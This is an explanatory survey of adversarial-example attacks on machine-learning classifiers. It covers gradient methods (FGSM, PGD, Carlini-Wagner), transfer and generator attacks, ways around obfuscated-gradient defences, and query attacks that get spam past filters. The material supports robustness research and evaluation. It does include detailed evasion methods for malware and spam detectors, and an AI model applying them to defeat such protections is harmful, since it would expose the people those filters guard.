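# Three ways to generate adversarial samples: perturbing valid inputs, transferring samples between models, and using generative adversarial networks

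## What is an adversarial sample, and how do the three families differ?

An adversarial sample, or adversarial example, is an input designed to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output, although a person would still label the input correctly. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. A spammer who alters words in a message to get it past a filter is making an adversarial sample. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the earliest known cases to 1988 and the first demonstrations on spam filters to 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute such samples and one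 group applied it to the deep neural networks that classify images.

*A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) sorts the ways of making adversarial samples into three families: making small changes to a valid input, reusing a sample made on another model, and using generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network learns to produce data that a second network cannot tell from real data. The families overlap a good deal because they describe different aspects of an attack, and a single attack can belong to all three.

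### The classifier, its loss and the size of a change

A classifier f takes an input x, a list of numbers called features, and returns a label. For a colour image, the features are the brightness values of the pixels. Most classifiers compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. The loss L(f(x), y) measures the classifier's error during training and is large when a class other than the true label y scores highest. A common choice of loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and about 3 when it is 5%. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the loss is low on many labelled examples.

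The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input so that the loss goes up. The input gradient is the useful quantity here: for each feature, it gives the rate at which the loss changes as that feature changes, and so it tells the attacker which pixels to brighten and which to darken. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, write the attacker's problem as a constrained maximisation:

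maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The attack succeeds if the model labelled x correctly and labels x′ wrongly. The bound ε is the perturbation budget. Without it the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. Dasgupta and Collins describe the trade-off using the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier's label changes. A perturbation that is too small leaves the sample on the original side of the boundary, while one that is too large moves it far across and produces something a person recognises as rubbish.

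The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of the change, and three norms are common:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single feature.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the change: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ0 is the number of features that change at all.

The three norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 16/255, the ℓ∞ budget that Wang and colleagues use in their benchmark, gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.06, an ℓ2 size of about 24 and an ℓ0 size of 150,528. Turning one black pixel white gives sizes of 1, about 1.7 and 3 in the same norms. A budget therefore means little without its norm. None of the three norms measures what a person would notice. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks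 on image classifiers, point out that the attacks they surveyed rely on the assumption that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. For example, a thief gains more when a face-recognition system mistakes them for the account holder than when it mistakes them for a stranger.

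### Attacks on a trained model and attacks on its training data

The attacks described so far assume a trained model. An attacker can also act earlier by inserting or altering examples in the training data, which is called "poisoning". Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" for attacks that modify the inputs to a model already in use. Dasgupta and Collins use the older terms "causative" for attacks on training data and "exploratory" for attacks that look for weaknesses in a trained classifier. Their abstract mentions only causative attacks, which is a little misleading because the three families in their fourth section are mostly ways of making inputs for a trained classifier.

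Attacks on training data and attacks on test inputs can overlap. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to the inputs they want the model to get wrong. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. Defenders also add adversarial samples to training sets, with the correct labels, so that the model learns to resist them. This is called adversarial training.

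### What the attacker knows

How an attacker can go about this depends mostly on what the target model, the one under attack, gives away.

| What the attacker has | How the attacker finds a useful change |
|---|---|
| The target's structure and parameters | Computes the input gradient exactly |
| The target's scores, for all classes or the top few | Sends many slightly different inputs and estimates the gradient, or searches at random for changes that lower the right score |
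| The target's label only | Searches along the decision boundary |
| No access to the target, but a surrogate model | Computes gradients on the surrogate and relies on transfer |

The top row, white-box access, is a strong assumption. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case. The other rows are all called "black-box", which causes some confusion. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, defines a black-box attacker as someone who knows only the inputs and the model's corresponding outputs. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the black-box attacker makes the sample without querying the target, which means sending it an input to see the output. Some attackers fall between white-box and black-box access, for example because they know the architecture but not the parameters.

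Queries cost money and can arouse suspicion. Estimates of how many an attacker needs vary with the setting. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000, whereas *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) says that attacks that receive only labels can need up to tens of thousands. Sometimes an attacker can't send any queries. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who writes malware to get past a victim's detector but can't test it on that detector first.

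The rows are ordered from most information to least, but published attacks do not always exploit the extra information. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to the case where the target returns a score for its top class only. With a limit of 100,000 queries, the adapted attack mostly did worse than an existing attack that used only the label.

Access to the target is also only part of what an attacker knows, and papers often leave the rest unstated. *GENADA* (2026), which attacks time-series models, advises training the surrogate on the target's training set, ideally with a similar architecture. In the review by Suya and colleagues, the largest group of attacks without query access uses a surrogate whose training data come from the same distribution as the target's. An attacker can benefit from such data without having them, by downloading a public model trained on them.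 Suya and colleagues found no published attack, at any level of access, in which the attacker has plenty of data that match the target's only partly or not at all, though they think this may be the most realistic case.

Models that share data usually share a label set too. If the surrogate sorts images into the same thousand classes as the target, "raise the loss for this class" means the same thing on both, which would not be true if the surrogate diagnosed pneumonia.

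Attackers also differ in what they know about the feature representation. An image classifier takes pixels as input, so an attacker can edit its input directly. A malware detector usually takes a vector of numbers that another program has computed from the file. An attacker working in this feature space must know which numbers the detector uses, and must still produce a working program in the problem space that yields the altered vector. Vassilev and colleagues list knowledge of the representation among the common grey-box assumptions and say that it matters in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where feature extraction comes before training.

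### The 2019 division

Dasgupta and Collins, both at the US Naval Research Laboratory, wrote their survey for defenders. Most of it treats the contest between a classifier and an attacker as a game and looks for good strategies for the classifier. Section 4 instead covers modeling the malicious data an attacker would produce, so that defenders can study its characteristics and train the classifier on it. Dasgupta and Collins describe "three popular techniques" for producing such data, without claiming that they are exhaustive or exclusive.

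Perturbation adds noise to a valid example until it just crosses the decision boundary. The attacker needs a model on which to check the perturbed examples, but usually cannot get the target model. Without transfer, the attacker must reconstruct the target by probing it, and every probe takes effort. The survey presents transfer as a way to get more use from the same probing, since one sample can fool several classifiers. The survey's account of GANs is less reliable. It says that a generator could alter a picture of a cat so that the discriminator labels it an airplane, but the discriminator in an ordinary GAN only classifies its input as real or generated. To produce a cat picture that is misclassified, the attacker must also include a classifier in the training.

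The three families describe different aspects of an attack, so a single attack can belong to more than one. Perturbation means that the sample starts from a valid input instead of being built from nothing. Transfer means that the attacker's information comes from another model rather than from the target's own parameters or answers. A GAN is a way to compute the sample, and an alternative to running a new search for each input. The survey's examples show this overlap, since it lists adversarial transformation networks, which are neural networks trained to output adversarial samples, under perturbation.

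### One attack in all three families

Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, built an attack that shows the overlap plainly. They took a classifier with known parameters as the surrogate and froze it. They then trained a generator, a network that takes in an image and puts out an altered one, in a loop:

1. Feed a batch of images, for example paintings, to the generator.
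2. Clip each output so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε.
3. Pass the clipped image and the original through the surrogate and compute a loss that grows as the surrogate's score for the original class falls.
4. Adjust the generator's parameters to raise that loss.

Once trained, the generator turns a new photograph into an adversarial sample in one pass, and the attacker sends that sample to a different model. The sample is a valid input plus a bounded change, which the generator computes using information from a surrogate model.

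With a budget of 10 brightness levels out of 255, a generator trained on paintings against the surrogate ResNet-152 changed the label that another network, VGG-19, gave to 86% of test photographs. Both networks had learned from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. When the surrogate was instead a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, so that surrogate and target shared neither data nor labels, the figure fell to 47%. Random noise of the same size managed 24%. (These rates count any change of label. Wang and colleagues count every sample that the target mislabels, including those it would have got wrong anyway.)

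The comparison does not isolate the effect of shared data, because the two surrogates also differ in architecture. Architecture matters too, since a generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 reached only 48% on ResNet-152, although both models had learned from ImageNet. The comparison still helps in interpreting the paper's headline success rates. The rates of about 99% in the abstract come from surrogates trained on the target's own data, and only the generator's training images came from a different dataset. The 88% in the conclusion, for the X-ray surrogate, requires perturbations of up to 32 levels, at which noise alone changes 61% of VGG-19's labels.

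This method is arguably not a GAN, strictly speaking, because the frozen classifier that its paper calls a discriminator never learns to tell real samples from generated ones. One of the attacks in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (Tapal and Bagley, 2026) does train both a generator and a discriminator. It targets a login system that recognises people by their brain waves, and it uses a surrogate that approximates the system's verification score. The attack penalises the size of the change instead of setting a hard limit. The surrogate learns from enrollment data, the recordings with which the system registers its users, so this attacker also starts with considerable information, and the paper therefore calls the attack grey-box.

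### How current surveys divide the field

Recent surveys mostly classify attacks by the attacker's access to the target model. Wang and colleagues separate white-box from black-box attacks and divide the latter into score-based, decision-based (labels only) and transfer-based. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) uses the same three black-box categories and adds that transfer attacks have no guarantee of success. Perturbation is not a separate family in this scheme, because the definition of an attack already limits how far a sample can be from a valid input. Transfer remains a category, and generators become one of six kinds of transfer attack.

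In practice, sorting attacks by access makes comparisons fair. Suya and colleagues took a baseline that a published attack had beaten, gave it the same surrogate models that attack had used, and overturned the published result. They list attack methods separately and describe that list as orthogonal to their sorting by attacker knowledge, whereas the 2019 list more or less combines the two.

The newer scheme also has problems. Hybrid attacks use both a surrogate and queries, and some attackers train a generator on surrogates and then refine it with the target's answers, so a generator is not always a pure transfer attack. *OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026) divides attacks by the source of the perturbation into gradient-based, query-based and generation-based, which makes generators a top-level category again and puts most transfer methods in the gradient-based category. A definition that starts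 from a valid input and a budget also excludes samples that a generator builds from scratch, because there is no original to measure the change against.

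## How is a valid input perturbed when the attacker can see inside the model?

An attacker with white-box access can compute the input gradient exactly, which turns the making of an adversarial sample into an optimisation problem. There are two common ways to state it. One asks for the smallest change that alters the label:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ y

The other form, which Wang and colleagues use, maximises the loss within a perturbation budget ε. In both forms, x′ must be a valid input, so every brightness value in an image has to stay between 0 and 1. In a targeted attack with chosen label t, the first form requires f(x′) = t and the second minimises the loss for t.

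Solving the first form of the problem gives a distance for each input, and papers report the average. Solving the second shows whether the attack succeeds on each input at a given ε, and papers report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly under attack. Attackers usually can't solve either form exactly because neural networks are too complicated. A successful attack proves that an adversarial sample exists, but a failed attack may simply have missed one.

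### A worked example with 100 features

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and labels the input by the sign of the total. Suppose it has 100 weights, each of size 0.1 (some positive, some negative), and gives an input a score of 0.5. The attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight by 0.06 and raises every feature that has a negative weight by 0.06. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006, so all 100 lower it by 0.6, to −0.1, and the label flips. With only 10 features, the same change to each would lower the score by just 0.06, to 0.44, and the attack would fail.

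Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this in general form: with n features and weights of average size m, a change of ε to every feature shifts the score by εmn. The largest change to any one feature stays the same as n grows, while the effect on the score keeps growing. In the example the smallest sufficient budget is 0.05 with 100 features and 0.5 with 10. (The argument holds the size of the weights fixed. If they shrink as features are added, the shift grows more slowly.)

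Random noise is much weaker. If a coin toss decides the direction of each 0.06 change, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift with 100 features is about 0.06 instead of 0.6. Flipping the label would take a shift more than eight times as large.

### The first gradient attacks

For a linear classifier the gradient of the score is just the list of weights, and it is the same everywhere. For other classifiers it varies from point to point, so the attacker has to recompute it after each step. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, did this for support vector machines and small neural networks. Their attacker wants a malicious file to get a low score g(x), and repeats the step

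x ← x − t · ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

where t is the step size and ∇g is the gradient of the score. Whenever x ends up further from the original than the budget allows, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. Biggio and colleagues push the score as low as the budget permits, because a defender could catch a sample that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly.

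The attack was tested on detectors of malicious PDF files that used counts of keywords in the file's structure as features. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF but adding one is easy, so the attack could only increase these counts. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of legitimate files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine. Since the linear model's gradient never changed, the attack kept adding the same keyword until its count reached a cap of 100, then moved on to the next.

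The neural networks appeared far more robust, partly because the search stalled after a few steps. Their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient there was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the sample towards known legitimate files, the search could continue and many more files evaded detection. Several later defences appeared strong for the same reason.

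Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked on the smallest-change form. The condition f(x + r) = t is awkward for an optimiser because a label jumps from one value to another, so they replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c · ‖r‖ + L(f(x + r), t), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here r is the change, and the constant c sets how much the size of r matters relative to the loss. They solved this with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and searched over c for the closest sample that still received the label t.

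On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, an average change of about 0.065 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a network with two hidden layers to 0% accuracy on its training images. Random noise about 15 times as large made the digits barely readable, but about half of them were still classified correctly.

### One step, then many

L-BFGS has to solve a fresh problem for each value of c, which is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced all of this with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

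x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The sign function reduces each gradient entry to +1 or −1, so every feature moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The worked example took the same step, but used the weights instead of the input gradient. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that taking the sign suits an ℓ∞ budget. Such a budget limits only the largest change, so there is no reason to move any feature by less than ε. The attacker then clips the result to the valid range.

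The method is exact for a linear classifier. On MNIST 3s and 7s, an attack at ε = 0.25 raised a logistic regression model's error from 1.6% to 99%. That perturbation is large, but the digits are almost purely black and white and people can still read them. At the same ε, a deeper network mislabelled 89.4% of the samples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues took such results as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing the pieces on which a network is exactly linear. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. This contradicts the strict form of the explanation, but a looser form may hold, since a network's output can change almost linearly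 along a path that crosses many short linear pieces. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the score of the target class rose almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version.

FGSM trusts the gradient at the starting point for the whole distance, even though the gradient changes along the way. The iterated form, which Carlini and Wagner credit to Kurakin and colleagues, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as projected gradient descent (PGD):

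x_(k+1) = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇L(f(x_k), y)) )

The projection Π moves each feature to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and inside the valid range. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the gradient then changes sign, later steps can lower the pixel again, which a one-step attack cannot do.

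Carlini and Wagner compared the one-step and iterated forms of the attack on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, using images the model had labelled correctly. One step was enough to make the model mislabel every image. When the attack had to produce a randomly chosen target label, one step succeeded on 2% of images and the iterated form on 99%.

An iterated search can still get stuck on a local peak, where every small move lowers the loss although a better point exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues therefore started PGD from random points within the budget. For five images from each of two datasets, they ran it from 100,000 starting points. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD would also resist those other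 attacks. Later tests partly supported this. Their adversarial training has remained much more effective than most defences, but the standard form of PGD missed many adversarial samples.

### Changing only a few features

FGSM and PGD with an ℓ∞ budget change nearly every pixel a little. An attacker may prefer to change a few features a lot, which corresponds to an ℓ0 budget. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced an attack of this kind, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It starts from the derivative of every class output with respect to every input feature. In the version that Carlini and Wagner describe, those outputs are the logits Z, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities in its last step. For a pair of pixels p and q and a target class t, the attack computes two sums:

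- α is the rate at which the target's logit rises as p and q increase: ∂Z_t/∂x_p + ∂Z_t/∂x_q.
- β is the same sum taken over all the other classes together.

Only pairs with α > 0 and β < 0 qualify, because changing them raises the target class's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes. The attack picks the pair with the largest value of −α · β, sets both pixels to an extreme value, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the label changes or it reaches its pixel limit.

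This greedy search never revisits a pixel it has changed, and it becomes slow on large inputs because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. On Inception v3, with 299 × 299 × 3 brightness values, each step would need about 2³⁶ operations, so Carlini and Wagner counted JSMA as failing on ImageNet. Their own ℓ0 attack starts by allowing every pixel to change. It finds an adversarial sample, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until it can't find another sample. With random targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 to 56 for two versions of JSMA.

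### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the smallest-change form and asked which penalty works best. The obvious choice, cross-entropy, has two weaknesses.

The loss can be higher when the model predicts the correct label than when it predicts a wrong one. With three classes, if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each, it predicts the correct label with a loss of 0.92. If it instead gives the correct class 0.45 and one rival 0.55, it predicts the wrong label, but the loss is 0.80. An attacker who maximises the loss would prefer the first case, even though the attack fails there because the model still classifies the input correctly.

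The steepness of cross-entropy and related penalties also changes greatly during the search. For one penalty built from probabilities, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large by the end, and the search reduces the penalty without limiting the size of the change.

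Their preferred penalty compares logits directly:

h(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

If the target's logit is 2 and its strongest rival's is 5, h is 3. It reaches 0 when the target draws level. The setting κ is a margin: with κ = 10, the search keeps going until the target leads by 10, which gives a sample that the model mislabels with high confidence. The full ℓ2 attack minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c · h(x′), in these steps:

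1. Write each pixel as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel is always valid and needs no clipping.
2. Run a gradient-based optimiser from the original image, and if necessary from several random points near it.
3. Repeat with different values of c, using binary search to find the smallest one that still produces the target label.
4. Round every pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels that a real image file can hold.

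The attacks succeeded on every image in all three datasets. For ℓ0 and ℓ2, they needed changes 2 to 10 times smaller than the best earlier attacks did. For ℓ∞, the gain was mostly in success rate, since the iterated gradient sign method already found changes of similar size. Carlini and Wagner say that on ImageNet they could produce any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their average change was about one brightness level (0.004) when any wrong label would do, but two to three levels (0.01) for the label the model considered least likely. The ℓ2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though it still took at most a few minutes per image.

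### One perturbation for many images

Every attack so far computes a new change for each input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a search for a single vector v that changes the label of most images when added to them. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images, skipping any whose label v already changes. For each of the others, it finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image, with v added, over the decision boundary, then adds that change to v and projects v back into the budget. It may need several passes over the set before v changes enough labels.

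The resulting vectors, computed from 10,000 training images with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 brightness levels out of 255, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new ImageNet images, depending on the network. A vector computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one for each of the thousand classes, still changed more than 30% of labels on one network. Many images received the same few labels, which suggests that these classes occupy large regions of input space. Adversarial training on ten such vectors helped one network only modestly, reducing the share of labels that a newly computed vector changed from 94% to 76%.

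The attacker needs white-box access only to compute v, and can then simply add v to each image. *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) describes an attack that takes similarly little computation to apply. It uses a 3 × 3 image filter optimised on the target model. Unlike v, the resulting perturbation depends on the image, because the filter responds mostly to edges. It changed 30% to 80% of labels, depending on the network. The changes are not always small, since Warnecke and Rieck keep the signal-to-noise ratio above 20 decibels, which allows an average change of up to a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 levels.

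### Decision trees, which have no useful gradient

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether feature 5 is below 0.3, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. Random forests and boosted trees add up the numbers from many trees. Their output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so none of the methods above can start.

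The thresholds offer another way in. They cut the input space into a finite number of boxes, and the score is the same throughout each box. The attacker has to find the nearest box with a different label. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that even deciding whether such a box exists is NP-complete, so no algorithm is likely to be fast in every case. Real models are usually more manageable. Kantchelian and colleagues translate the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of problem for which good solvers exist:

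- Each question in the trees becomes a variable that is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.
- Constraints keep the answers consistent. For example, a feature below 0.3 must also be below 0.5.
- Each leaf becomes a variable, and constraints make exactly one leaf active per tree, the one that the answers lead to.
- A further constraint requires the active leaves to add up to a score on the other side of the boundary.
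- The solver minimises the distance from the original input, in the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.

The answer is the smallest possible change, which gradient attacks on neural networks aren't guaranteed to find. A second algorithm is faster but doesn't have this guarantee. It calculates how changing a single feature would affect the total, and changes the features one at a time.

On a handwritten-digit task, boosted trees and random forests could be fooled with smaller changes than any other model tested, including a neural network, even though their gradient is zero and their accuracy was competitive. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that trees are extremely non-linear, so near-linearity can't be the only cause of adversarial samples. They also used the fast algorithm to generate more than 11 million adversarial samples during training, which made a boosted model much harder to fool without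 reducing its accuracy.

### Hidden gradients and defences that seemed to work

Many defences for neural networks worked by making the gradient useless, often by accident. In defensive distillation, a well-known example, the defender trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, then uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network with the same division. The defender removes the division when the second network goes into use. If T is 100, the network's logits are then about 100 times larger than usual.

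Enlarging the logits barely affects the labels but makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss unusable. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 3. Its probability is about 95%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises the lead to 300 without moving the decision boundary. The probability of the wrong class is now about 10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too.

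In the original tests of defensive distillation, the success rate of attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses logits, succeeded on 100% of images, with only slightly larger changes to the images than on an undefended network. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) also modified a standard attack by scaling the logits back down and making two other small changes, and got the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images.

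Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes and give a way round each:

| What the defence does | Why the gradient fails | How the attacker gets round it |
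|---|---|---|
| Includes a step with no derivative, or an unstable one | The gradient is missing or wrong | Runs the step as normal, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Changes the input or network at random | One gradient reflects only one random draw | Averages the gradient over many draws |
| Runs a long chain of repeated computation | The gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes | Rewrites the input in terms of other variables, so that the gradient need not pass through the chain |

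Accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% on MNIST for the seventh. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not hide gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is flawed. A test is suspect if a one-step attack beats an iterated one, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if random sampling finds adversarial samples that the gradient attack missed. It is also suspect if a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, or if an unlimited budget doesn't bring it to 100%. Other researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of these signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns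 against this because the signs don't cover every case of hidden gradients, particularly in defences that add random noise.

### Standard attack suites

Checklists leave a lot to the people running the test, who often invented the defence and have little incentive to tune an attack against it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein trace much of the overestimation of robustness to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy.

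Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. The replacement loss is a ratio of differences between logits:

−(Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Z_i) / (Z_(1) − Z_(3))

where Z_(1) and Z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, it equals −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.25, so a defence can't hide the gradient by inflating them.

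AutoAttack combines four attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the new loss, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and a black-box attack that sends 5,000 queries. The black-box attack matters most when the gradient is hidden, because it doesn't use one. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. They present it as a minimum test, since a fixed suite can miss weaknesses that an attack designed for a specific defence would find.

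The public leaderboard *RobustBench* ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and outside researchers can submit custom attacks that lower that accuracy further. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the leaderboard lists 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 30 ImageNet models at 4/255. The table shows some of the stronger entries and, for comparison, a weaker ImageNet model. The CIFAR-10 figures come from a March 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard in *Auto-ART* (2026). The ImageNet figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which reran the tests on 1,000 images.

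| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal, 2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal, 2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 (Xu, 2023) | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-S (Singh, 2023) | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-B (Rodriguez-Munoz, 2024) | 79.1% | 53.1% |
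| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 (Chen, 2024) | 69.6% | 42.4% |

These results show roughly how much progress has been made on CIFAR-10 at about the same budget, from 47% for Mądry's model to 59.53% for a 2019 model used as an example in RobustBench's software guide, and then to 66%. They may not be the records, because the CIFAR-10 models in the table date from 2020 to 2023, while the leaderboard has entries from 2024, and the ImageNet comparison left out some leading models.

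Images that the model got wrong before any attack also lower its robust accuracy. The first model in the table mislabels 34% of images under attack, but it mislabels 11% even without one. The attack therefore succeeds on about a quarter of the images the model had labelled correctly.

The choice of attack also affected the ImageNet results. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 2 to 6 percentage points lower than under PGD with 100 steps. The gap was widest for the WideResNet-50-2 in the table, which scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. A smaller model, XCiT-S12, scored lower than the WideResNet under PGD (46.0%) but higher under AutoAttack (43.1%).

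## How is a valid input perturbed when the attacker sees only the model's answers?

An attacker without the model's parameters can't compute the input gradient, but can still send inputs and use the answers to learn where the decision boundary lies. Each answer gives only a little information, so papers on these attacks report the number of queries per sample as well as the success rate. The number of queries depends heavily on whether the model returns scores or only a label.

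### Querying a spam filter

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied a spammer who doesn't know the filter's parameters but can send messages to a test account and see which ones get through. The spammer starts with one spam message that the filter blocks and one legitimate message that it accepts, and looks for the smallest change that gets the spam delivered. In the simplest version, the size of a change is the number of words added or disguised.

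The filters were linear, and each feature recorded whether a word was present. The attack begins with the legitimate message and treats it as the spam message plus a long list of word changes. It then shortens the list:

1. Undo one change. If the message still gets through, leave it undone.
2. Replace two changes with a single new one, and keep the replacement if the message still gets through.
3. Repeat until neither step works.

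Lowd and Meek prove that the attack changes at most twice as many words as necessary to get past the filter. It doesn't have to reconstruct the whole filter, which would be hard because even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete.

They tested the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run took 261,000 queries and changed 23 words on one filter, and took 119,000 queries and changed 10 words on the other. With lists of only 1,000 words, the medians fell to between 9,000 and 25,000 queries. More than half the runs came within 17% of the lowest possible cost. These figures exclude the runs in which the attack never found a feature that flipped the label, which were 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other. Dasgupta and Collins report the 17% but say the attack needed "a few thousand queries",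 which is too low.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the model returns a score for every class, the attacker can measure the gradient by trial. They raise one feature slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the losses:

∂L/∂x_i ≈ [L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

Here e_i is a change to feature i alone, and h is a small number. This takes two queries per feature, so one gradient for an image of 150,528 brightness values takes 301,056 queries. Ten steps of PGD would take about 3 million.

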